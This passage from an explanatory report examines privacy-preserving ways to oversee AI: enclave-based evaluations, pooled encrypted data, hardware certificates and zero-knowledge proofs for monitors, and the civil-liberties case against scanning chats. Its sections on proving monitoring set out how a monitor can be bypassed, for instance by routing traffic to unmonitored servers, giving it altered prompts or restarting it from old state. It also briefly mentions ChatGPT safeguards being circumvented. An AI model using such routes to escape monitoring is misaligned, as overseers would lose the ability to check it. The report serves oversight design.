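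In the second pilot, the UK AI Safety Institute wanted to test Anthropic's model without showing Anthropic the questions, and Anthropic wanted to allow the test without handing over the model. Keeping the questions secret matters in tests about biological weapons, where the questions themselves may be dangerous. The two organizations placed the model and the questions in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and both sides had to approve it. The enclave then produced certificates showing that only the approved code had run. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

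Neither side had a secret to protect in this trial. The model was GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the biology questions came from a public dataset. The trial showed that a government body and an AI company could share control of a test, but neither learned anything about a frontier model. Beers and Toner expect that much larger models will need significant engineering work, though they consider the basic research problems solved.

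The second pilot also examined a model rather than how people used it. The Dailymotion arrangement is closer to monitoring AI in use, and Beers and Toner suggest using it on chatbot logs to study how often the answers are toxic. A regulator could do this without receiving any conversations. But in every OpenMined deployment they describe, the company could refuse any question, and they think legislation may be necessary for research that companies don't want to allow. Anthropic's more recent pilot with outside research groups gave the company even more control, since it collected the data itself.

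### Whether rivals will pool their secrets

Joint computation among AI companies or their customers would require competitors to enter figures they normally hide. Abbe and colleagues addressed a similar problem in finance. They argued that regulators lacked early warning of the 2007–2009 financial crisis partly because banks treat their risks as trade secrets. Their method would let banks publish the industry's total exposure without revealing any one bank's position. They demonstrated it on property loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010, and it produced the correct total.

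However, that demonstration used figures that were already public, and the three banks took no part in it. It shows that the arithmetic works on realistic data, but not whether banks would be willing to contribute their own. Abbe and colleagues' better evidence is Markit, a company to which dealers in credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, began sending confidential prices in the early 2000s. The contributors included Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Deutsche Bank, which competed with one another daily. They had to trust Markit with prices it could read, and in return they received a useful common set of valuations.

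Rivals have since pooled secret data through cryptography as well. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a platform called SCRAM, which computes statistics about cyberattacks from encrypted company records. Companies had often refused to give such records to a trusted third party because that party could suffer a breach, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. SCRAM's operators cannot read what the companies submit, and every participant must use its own key to unlock the result, so a company that dislikes the computation can withhold its key.

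MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven companies, with average revenues of $24 billion, supplied data on 50 security incidents. A later paper from the team, *Mind the Gap* by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, counts six companies in the computation. The costliest failures involved malware, communication over unauthorised network ports and poor management of security logs, each with total losses above $1 million. Every company said it already blocked unauthorised ports, and none could have learned from its own records that this defence was failing so expensively across the group.

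Recruiting the first participants was difficult. In Vumetric's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* (2020), one of the people behind the project said that many of the firms they approached wanted to see the results of the first computation before contributing their own data. Participation grew afterwards. Reynolds and colleagues collected data from 25 large US firms in one industry, covering January 2021 to June 2023. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues) used data from 83 municipalities. Towns don't compete for customers, so the 25 firms are the more relevant precedent for AI. Those firms already belonged to the same information-sharing organisation, which probably made them easier to recruit.

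Researchers who can't see the inputs also can't do ordinary data cleaning. From the 25 firms, Reynolds and colleagues received totals, such as the number of incidents and the combined losses, and counts of incidents in each of five ranges of loss. If a firm typed $5,000,000 for a loss of $50,000, the total would be almost $5 million too high and nobody could look up the entry. An automatic check before upload can catch some errors, but not a plausible wrong number. The firms also rated their own defences, and the ports example shows how far such ratings can differ from what happens in an attack.

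### Questions that nobody thought to ask

In all of these systems, the parties chose the questions in advance. SCRAM's participants filled in a fixed set of fields, and InfoJobs calculated a fixed set of fairness measures. If an AI agent starts causing a type of harm that the form doesn't list, that harm will be missing from the totals or counted under the wrong heading.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, simulated audits with different levels of access. Auditors who received only group statistics could measure disparities accurately, even with noise added for privacy, but they couldn't investigate the causes. Zaccour and colleagues favour letting auditors analyse detailed records remotely without direct access to them. PySyft comes close to this, because a researcher who gets an unexpected answer can write a follow-up question,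 although the company must approve it and it must fit within the remaining privacy budget.

Joint computation could help when an attacker uses keys stolen from five companies and each company holds its own records. The five could secretly count how many of them had sent files to a suspicious address. Even if nobody had suspected the address, they could find it with private set intersection, a form of MPC that reveals the entries that several lists share and keeps the rest hidden. But they would first have to decide to compare addresses, and an attacker who used a different address for each victim would leave no match.

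Most of these systems also work in batches. The 25 firms, for example, pooled two and a half years of incidents at once. Computation causes some of the delay, but most of it comes from people having to agree on definitions, prepare the records and approve the code. Abbe and colleagues estimated that a secret sum needs two exchanges of messages, each taking at most two or three seconds over the internet, and that it stays fast with several thousand participants. The parties could approve a few standing questions once and have their computers answer them every hour, as InfoJobs's daily dashboard partly does. But new attacks raise new questions, and those would still have to wait for every owner's consent.

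## The case for proofs of which model and monitor ran

The researchers who studied Dailymotion's recommendations through OpenMined's software had to assume that the company had loaded its complete log. Any scheme that hides the records has this weakness, because whoever receives the result cannot check it against them. Suppose a provider tells a regulator that its private monitor flagged 40 conversations last week. The regulator cannot tell from that count whether the provider ran an old monitor that misses new attacks, showed the monitor only half its traffic, or served some customers a different model from the one it declared.

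Supporters of proof conclude that a private monitor's report is worth little unless an outsider can check which model and monitor ran. With that check, they think, no outsider needs to see much content. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that preventing misuse may not require collecting people's chats. A provider could instead prove that every run of its model passes through the required access controls, safety filters and logging.

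Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but applicants still want evidence that it used the declared model and rules. The agency could cheat by swapping the model, feeding it an altered application or changing the score afterwards. A provider could do all three with a monitor, and it also has reason to keep the rules secret, since attackers would study them.

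Bicakci notes that a proof can show that approved software processed an unaltered input, but not that the resulting judgement was fair or correct. A provider could therefore hold valid certificates for a monitor that misses most attacks.

### Certificates from sealed hardware

The hardware route uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), shielded processors that can sign a statement of which software they have loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a three-step method for testing a model inside a TEE when the model's provider and the auditor don't trust each other.

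In the first, which is optional, the provider checks the signed fingerprint of the TEE's software and uploads its encrypted model. The TEE then compresses the model to fit its limited memory and signs a record linking the fingerprints of the original and compressed versions.

The second step is the audit, for which the auditor and the regulator have already agreed on the test code and questions. The auditor uploads these in encrypted form to a fresh TEE, and the provider uploads the model, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall score. It also signs a record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions, and posts the record to a public log.

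In the third step, people use the model. A TEE fetches the published records and stops if the fingerprint of the model it has loaded doesn't match them. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the response and the audit score. A user who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good score can take that statement to the regulator.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). Compression probably explains most of the difference, since the compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% outside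 the enclave. The gap matters because the design lets a provider audit the compressed version and then serve the full one. The certificate proves that the compressed version was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

The prototype was also far too slow for ordinary use. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares an ordinary processor with a GPU and leaves out the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as low as fivefold on GPUs that support confidential computing, but they did not build that version.

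### From a single test to continuous monitoring

An audit runs once, on questions chosen in advance, while a monitor has to judge whatever arrives over months. Monitoring can still reuse much of the audit's design. The approved monitor replaces the test code, a live conversation replaces the questions, and the TEE releases a safety signal instead of a score.

The TEE would then sign a record for every conversation. Bicakci's design for grant applications shows what such a record could contain: fingerprints of the original document and of the cleaned-up text that the model read, a fingerprint of the model and its scoring rules, the time, and the output. In the case of the bank with the stolen credentials, a regulator could use such a record to confirm, without reading the thief's request for a network script, that the approved monitor had examined it.

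The record has to tie the verdict to the same prompt that the main model answered. Otherwise, the provider could give the monitor a harmless version of the prompt. Bicakci's system cleans each document outside the TEE, so an auditor would have to repeat the cleaning on the original file and compare fingerprints to check the input. A monitor that reads the prompt inside the TEE, right after decryption, avoids this step.

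Giving a monitor memory across sessions is harder. Schnabl and colleagues run each user session in a fresh virtual machine with its memory wiped, so that nothing can leak from one user to the next. A monitor built this way could not connect the thief's harmless question on the first night with the requests that followed. To do that, it would have to save encrypted notes between sessions and prove each time that it had reloaded the latest ones. Without that proof, an operator could restart the monitor from a copy saved before the thief arrived, and every certificate would still be valid.

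An auditor also has to keep track of the monitor's updates. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs of hardware certificates and code changes that let an auditor check months later what ran on a given day. This works best when the source code is public. If the monitor has to stay secret, a regulator could inspect the code privately and publish only its fingerprint, but everyone else would then have to trust the regulator's inspection.

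### Proving that no traffic bypassed the monitor

Suppose a provider has 100 servers and runs the approved monitor on 95 of them. The regulator receives valid certificates from those 95 and nothing from the other five. Better hardware or cryptography wouldn't reveal the missing five, because a proof can show that a computation took place but can't rule out others. The weakest point in the case for proofs is showing that no computation went unreported, and each available remedy works against only some ways of cheating.

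One remedy is for customers' software to refuse to send prompts to a server that doesn't run the approved monitor. As Gloria Z points out, an auditor's check is much like the one client software already performs at the start of a session, so thousands of customers would in effect be inspecting the provider all day. That makes it hard for the provider to move an honest customer, such as a bank, to an unmonitored server without its knowledge. But a criminal customer has no reason to insist on being monitored, and a provider could privately agree to let a favoured client skip the monitor.

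Another approach is to make the model unable to run without the monitor. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a research design in which the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay encrypted in storage. A key server releases the decryption key only to a small program called the loader, after checking the loader's certificate. Anthropic suggests that the loader might one day also require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model.

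This rule would be very good at catching mistakes. Under it, Anthropic would have learned on the first day that its contractors' biological-weapons classifiers were off, because the model would have stopped answering. The rule is weaker against a dishonest provider, because a company that trained a model can keep a second copy of the weights. Anthropic is also exploring key servers run by other parties, but those servers would control only the copies encrypted under their keys.

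A regulator could also compare the number of tokens monitored with a figure the provider keeps for another purpose, such as billing. The TEE would sign a daily count of the tokens it had monitored, and it would number the conversations so that a missing record left a gap. If the provider billed 10 billion tokens on Tuesday and the certificates covered 9.6 billion, the provider would have to explain the other 400 million. Providers already count tokens for every request, so this check would add little work. It would miss unbilled traffic, including the work of the provider's own agents, and a provider willing to run a secret server might also falsify its billing records.

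Electricity use is harder to disguise than a billing record, but no provider yet reports it for individual requests. The most thorough approach would be to account for every chip in a data centre and every cable that leaves it. Gloria Z's long-term aim is a verifiable data centre of this kind, built up from confidential AI services that companies already sell. Inspectors would need access to buildings, and they could still miss an undeclared one. None of this covers a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer, because no provider is involved to certify anything.

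### Proofs from mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the chip maker's signature with mathematics. The provider publishes two commitments, c for the monitor's weights w and h for the conversation x. For a verdict v, it then proves this statement:

There are a w and an x such that Commit(w) = c, Commit(x) = h and Monitor(w, x) = v

The regulator sees only c, h, v and the proof. The same method can show that a committed model gave a particular answer if the answer replaces the verdict.

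To make the proof, the provider rewrites the monitor as a long series of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a classic shortcut shows how someone can check such a result without repeating it. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. The ordinary method of multiplying them takes about n³ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

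A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 3n² multiplications, which for tables with 4,000 rows is 48 million instead of 64 billion. If C is wrong anywhere, the test exposes the error unless r cancels it. When the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime p, the chance of such a cancellation is at most 1 in p. Modern proof systems apply related checks to committed numbers, so the checker never sees the tables.

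The regulator therefore has little work to do, but the provider has to do cryptographic operations on the numbers from every step of the calculation. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that these proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. In April 2026, Bicakci called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. If a proof takes 1,000 times as long as the computation itself, an answer that takes ten seconds to produce takes almost three hours to prove.

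In 2024, the zkLLM system proved one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Newer systems are presumably faster, but each pass produces only one token, and a long answer needs hundreds. This suggests proving the monitor's computation instead of the main model's, because a monitor can be much smaller and may need only one pass to choose a category.

Even so, at 15 minutes per proof, a provider with a million conversations a day would need about 10,400 processors working around the clock. Spot checks would take far less computing. Each day, the provider would commit to all its conversations and verdicts, and the auditor would then choose 100 at random for the provider to prove, which would take about 25 hours of processor time. If the provider had faked 1% of the verdicts, the auditor would have a 63% chance of catching at least one on the first day and more than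 a 99.9% chance within a week. A single faked verdict would almost certainly go undetected, which is a serious gap if the provider is protecting one particular customer. Spot checks also cover only the conversations on the provider's list, so they can't show that the list is complete.

### What providers offer already

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates how ready such tools are. It sorts 20 mechanisms for governing AI in use into three categories. Monitoring mechanisms produce evidence about what a system does, verification mechanisms show whether that evidence is trustworthy, and enforcement mechanisms limit what the system can do. Ansari based the ratings on research papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on May 22, 2026.

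| Category | Currently deployable | Further off |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (6) | Token counts; reasoning and cache counts; region of service; account identity | Sorting work by the parts of a model it activates (near-term); energy per request (speculative) |
| Verification (7) | Signed tool calls; evaluation reports; citations of sources; visible reasoning | TEE attestation (near-term); zero-knowledge proofs and hardware certificates for each output (requires R&D) |
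| Enforcement (7) | Access control; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; agent permissions; sandboxes; shutdown | None |

"Near-term" means roughly two to three years, and "requires R&D" means five to ten. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms are rated as currently deployable, which means only that a major provider has the underlying technology in production. Anthropic and Google, for example, sign parts of their models' reasoning so their own systems can detect tampering, but outsiders can't use those signatures to verify which model ran. Several providers offer evaluation reports, but none signs the results cryptographically. The tools that matter most to the case for proofs are therefore the least developed.

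Ansari also rates how well each of the 20 mechanisms would work against different adversaries. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state that runs AI on its own servers, and TEE attestation is one of only three that would partly work. The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater repeated seven of them, agreed on five and was one level more cautious on the other two.

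The paper states that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference (running a model inside a TEE). This is correct for Anthropic if it refers to products. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks, but Anthropic described the work as an early sketch and said it was too soon to forecast what features might follow. Chips also did not yet have a well-established way to protect memory shared with the processors that run the model, so Anthropic planned to rely on its computing suppliers to secure their buildings and the software that manages their machines.

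The statement about OpenAI was out of date within three weeks. OpenAI introduced a service called Private Inference on September 29, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25 that a small group of customers was testing it, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). Prompts and responses stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware, and customers can verify the software that hardware runs. The service is still in alpha and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

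Ansari's choice of companies also makes the technology look less mature than it is. The paper leaves out Microsoft's cloud because it mostly resells OpenAI's models, but Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a TEE and lets anyone check which versions of the model, software and system prompt are approved. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the Canadian AI company runs models in confidential virtual machines and has Intel's attestation service check them. Google Cloud is working with Apple to extend Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing users' AI requests privately, to Google's machines. An open-source prototype, *OpenPcc* (2026), serves language models on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs that are already on the market. It produces separate evidence for each chip, so customers can check each one independently.

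### Which could run on live traffic

| Route | Cost compared with an ordinary run | Delay | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own signature | Very small | Almost none | The provider |
| TEE on an ordinary processor | About 48 times in Schnabl and colleagues' test | Minutes for each answer | The chip maker or cloud company, and the inspected code |
| TEE with a confidential GPU | Perhaps 5 times, by Schnabl and colleagues' estimate | Short enough for services on sale | The makers of both chips, and the inspected code |
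| Zero-knowledge proof | Several orders of magnitude | Minutes to hours, after the answer | The proof system, and whoever approved the committed monitor |

Only the hardware route could cover all of a large provider's live traffic now. Its main disadvantage is that a single flaw in a chip can undermine every certificate from that type of chip. A provider could run the same check on TEEs from different makers and let a regulator choose which certificate to believe, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a break in any one of them would then expose the confidential data. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a chip maker, and a regulator could reasonably ask for them as spot checks on a small monitor, but they are too slow to use for blocking requests or to accompany every alert.

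The monitor is easier to certify than the main model. Gloria Z notes that frontier models are too large to fit in a single TEE, so a provider has to link many protected chips and prove the state of each. A monitor small enough to fit on one confidential GPU doesn't have that problem. A provider could today run the monitor and the program that decrypts prompts inside a TEE, keep the main model on ordinary servers, and prove that the approved monitor had examined each prompt. Customers would get evidence of monitoring, but the provider could still read their prompts on the ordinary servers.

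OpenAI's pilot instead starts by sealing the model. 凤凰网 describes Private Inference and the automated safety review in Private Safety Processing as two components of one package. A certificate for Private Inference doesn't verify the safety review unless the software that the hardware measures includes the reviewer's code. If a provider seals only the model, customers gain privacy, but neither they nor a regulator can confirm that any monitor checked the conversations.

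## The case against scanning private AI conversations

Civil-liberties advocates object to machines as well as people reading private AI conversations, and think a company should build its service so that it can't read them. A certificate can prove that an approved monitor read a conversation, but to these advocates it only confirms that the scanning they oppose took place.

Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, set out the current position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group. Encrypted messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use mathematics to keep the operator from reading people's messages, but AI features can weaken that protection. Portnoy and Klosowski worry less about features that run entirely on the phone than about those that need more computing power and send the text to a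 company's server. They question whether a trusted execution environment (TEE) on that server solves the problem. dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, summarises a similar argument written for the American Civil Liberties Union, which holds that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially when it must keep out a company as powerful as Meta, which runs the service. dkg argues that people who want an AI in their chats should run it on their own devices.

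Consent is a further difficulty, because more than one person writes a chat. Meta has announced Side Chat, a feature that will let WhatsApp users ask Meta's AI for help with a conversation in progress. The user who asks has agreed to send the messages to a server, but the other people in the chat may not have. EFF wants a device's built-in AI to have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. That rule would still not require the other people's consent.

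### What advocates fear from a scanner

Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal, makes the broadest objection. He described AI companies as scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst to human reviewers, and he thinks this is becoming the largest surveillance system ever built (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

Opponents of scanning judge a system by what a future owner or government could make it search for, so today's list of forbidden subjects does little to reassure them. A program that reads every conversation for signs of a planned attack can look for something else as soon as its owner changes the instructions. If the monitor is a language model, the change may be a single sentence. Changing "plans for violence" to "plans for a strike" would make the same system find union organisers. Users wouldn't notice, because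 providers keep their detection rules secret so that attackers can't work around them.

Scanning private conversations can lead to innocent people being reported to police. Even if the monitor and its human reviewers wrongly reported only one user in 100,000, a chatbot with 300 million users would send police reports on about 3,000 innocent people. Some would be novelists, and others would be describing frightening thoughts because they wanted help. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell a chatbot, including messages from people with mental-health problems. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

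People who expect someone to read their conversations may also stop asking some questions. Barczentewicz gives the example in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* of someone with a worrying symptom who doesn't feel safe raising it with an AI and so never does. The argument isn't based on data, and the effect would be hard to measure because logs don't include questions people decided not to ask. But the fear of human readers has some basis. Cox (2026) reported in *Humans Are Reading Your ChatGPT Conversations* that contractors were reading real users' prompts.

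Marlinspike would watch the models instead of the users. Companies would train narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check general-purpose ones. This suits some harms, such as an agent exceeding its permissions. It would do little about the thief with the bank's credentials, because a model that explains an error message to a thief is behaving as it should. Checking a model while people are using it also means reading its answers, which often repeat what the user wrote. Only tests on invented conversations avoid this, but they can't show what is happening in real ones.

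### The precedent of photos and messages

Advocates have had this argument before, when Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a list of known child abuse images. The phone would compare digital fingerprints of the pictures, and Apple would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches, which an employee would then review. This is called client-side scanning because the search happens on the user's own device, before the content is encrypted. Apple presented it as a way to find illegal images without looking through everyone's photos.

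Fourteen security researchers, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, replied that October in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), they argued that searching everyone's phone has much the same effect as tapping everyone's communications. Criminals could evade the scanning, governments could demand additions to the list of banned material, and users couldn't check the list because its contents are illegal to view. Apple postponed the plan within weeks of announcing it and dropped it in December 2022. The next year, Apple told a child-safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

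The European Union has argued over the same issue since 2022, when the European Commission proposed rules against child sexual abuse that would have covered encrypted messages. Opponents call the proposal Chat Control. In November 2025, the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted a position that no longer required companies to scan all private messages, according to *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Negotiators have since provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. An interim regulation adopted in July 2026 lets providers scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 3, 2028.

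The remaining dispute is about how far that voluntary power should extend. At least nine governments want it to cover known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament wants searches only for known material, aimed at specific users and approved in advance by a judge, a condition its negotiators have insisted on. The campaigner Breyer (2026) writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The talks ended without agreement in December, as Lekander (2026) reported in *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*, so the interim rules continue.

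Child-protection groups have a good answer on known images. The Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles lists of such images, says that matching is effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. A fingerprint match finds copies of a particular picture and reveals nothing about other photos. Grooming has no fingerprint, so a program that looks for it has to interpret what people write to each other. Critics of Apple's plan feared that photo scanning would lead to this kind of interpretation. Monitors for AI conversations start with it, because a plan to rob a bank can be worded in endless ways.

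The comparison with private messaging also has a weakness for privacy advocates. Scanning messages between friends introduces a third party, but a chatbot provider's software already has to process each prompt to answer it, whatever the provider's policy on scanning. Advocates can reply that processing a question to answer it differs from processing it to report the person who asked.

### Services whose operators cannot read the prompts

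Several companies have built AI services on this principle. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple says that its servers use the data only to answer the request and then delete it, that its engineers cannot look inside a running machine, and that researchers can inspect the software. Only approved kinds of logs and statistics leave the server, so reviewers have no conversations to read. Apple has limited misuse mainly by restricting the service to certain uses, such as rewriting text or making custom emoji. Barczentewicz argues in *Trustworthy privacy for AI* that Apple could open these models fully to outside developers without much extra risk to users' data. That may be right about privacy, but opening the models would remove the main limit on misuse from a service that no one monitors for abuse.

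Microsoft previewed confidential inferencing on its Azure cloud in 2024, starting with a model that transcribes speech. The customer's software encrypts the recording so that only a verified trusted execution environment (TEE) can open it. Microsoft's usual abuse monitoring lets authorised employees look up flagged requests, but they can't read requests encrypted this way, so any check on content would have to run inside the TEE.

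Meta offers private conversations with its AI on WhatsApp. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes how they run in TEEs built on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips, which Meta's administrators cannot access. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports flaws in WhatsApp's system for private AI features, and Meta fixed them before launch. The private chat accepts and produces only text, which keeps out the abuse images that providers most often scan for. Marlinspike's chatbot, Confer, is meant as an alternative to services whose operators can read chats if necessary, according to heise's *Confer*. He says only users can read their chats.

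A research design called Talaria goes further and keeps the text away from the main model's own hardware. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, split the work between a sealed virtual machine that the customer controls and the provider's ordinary graphics processors. The sealed machine turns the prompt into a table of numbers, E, and adds a random table, M, to hide it. The provider multiplies the sum by the model's secret weights, W, and returns

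(E + M) × W = E × W + M × W

The sealed machine works out M × W from a calculation done during setup, then subtracts it to get the true result. In tests, attempts to reconstruct the text from what the provider saw recovered 1.34% of tokens on average, compared with over 97.5% without the protection. The provider can still restrict which software runs in the sealed machine. Huang and colleagues include this control mainly to stop customers from stealing the model, and it wouldn't reveal that a customer was asking for help with a weapon.

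A sealed service keeps some safeguards. The model can still refuse a request, a filter inside the TEE can block an answer, and the operator can limit how many requests an account makes. The operator also keeps the model's weights, so users can't retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, as they can with a downloaded model. But the operator can no longer investigate. It can't search last month's conversations for a newly discovered attack, connect one suspicious request with another, or tell anyone about a threat. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, in *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), makes the same point about Signal, which almost certainly carries illegal activity that nobody at the company knows about.

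A TEE can also contain a scanner that reports to the outside, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is meant to. Advocates would count that as scanning, no matter how well the hardware keeps employees out.

### Strong privacy with exceptions

OpenAI's chief executive accepts much of the advocates' case. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that conversations with AI may be among the most sensitive records people ever have, and that they need the same protection as talks with a doctor or lawyer. He wanted to keep them private even from OpenAI's employees. But automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and human reviewers could examine the gravest risks: threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, or a massive cyberattack.

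Altman's position is consistent, since doctors and lawyers also have exceptions to confidentiality, but those exceptions work differently from OpenAI's. A doctor who warns the police about a patient is acting on something the patient chose to share, and nobody else was listening to the appointment. OpenAI's exceptions apply to very few conversations, but its software has to scan all of them to find those few.

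On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were two members of her family and, at a secondary school, five children and a teacher. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that an automated system had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees looked at the posts, which described gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

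O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under its newer criteria, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. After the police named the attacker, the company found that she had used a second account. Turki (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that Altman apologised in April and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

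The monitor produced a warning in this case, and people decided not to act on it. Opponents of scanning can fairly say that reading more conversations wouldn't have helped. But a sealed service would never have produced the warning, and it is unknown whether the police could have used it to prevent the attack. Advocates of sealed services have to accept that this design would sometimes miss such a warning, and argue that the protection it gives everyone else justifies that risk.

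ChatGPT's responses to users are at issue as well as OpenAI's silence. An amended lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker 3D-print a high-capacity magazine and generated elaborate shooting scenarios, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports that a journalist found the chatbot taught her how to get around its safeguards. If so, Marlinspike's advice to watch the model would have been useful here, because a better-behaved model would have refused the requests without anyone reading the messages.

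Reporting a user to the authorities has led to an arrest in at least one case. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In May 2026, federal agents gave two months of his ChatGPT messages to the local sheriff's office, where an officer judged that they showed rehearsal and planning. Police found that he had also been harassing the woman by phone and text, and arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The woman had saved many of his messages to her, so the police could check what he had told the chatbot against what he had done.

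### Whether providers should have to tell the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It published no earlier figure for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It also published no breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell how many referrals concerned real threats or how many led police to visit someone who had been writing fiction. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027.

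The same announcement included further restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs of violence. Most people would probably support each of these changes, and OpenAI announced them openly. Still, in about a year the company loosened its criteria for police reports and began limiting what ChatGPT tells even historians about past attacks. This is some evidence for the advocates' claim that the rules tend to widen, though not that they do so in secret.

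Some Canadians want the law to set the threshold for reporting users. CIPPIC, an internet-law clinic, notes that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering and health professionals must report some patients who pose a serious threat, but AI companies have no comparable duty. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compares chatbots to email and told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) proposes requiring companies to publish their standards and yearly number of disclosures before any threshold is lowered.

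An AI company partly resembles both a therapist and an email company. People confide in a chatbot and it answers, as a therapist would, whereas an email company only carries messages. But a therapist can use training and knowledge of the patient to judge a threat, while a reviewer at OpenAI sees a few pages of text from a stranger. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* argues for voluntary standards, developed with police and health professionals, rather than a strict duty that would change what kind of business an AI company is.

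A duty to report would also give companies a reason to build services whose conversations they can't read, because they would face penalties for failing to report what they know. To prevent that, a government would have to require companies to monitor conversations, and it would then face the dispute the EU has had over mandatory scanning since 2022. Geist's proposal avoids this problem because publishing standards and totals gives companies no reason to stop monitoring.

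### What better technology can fix

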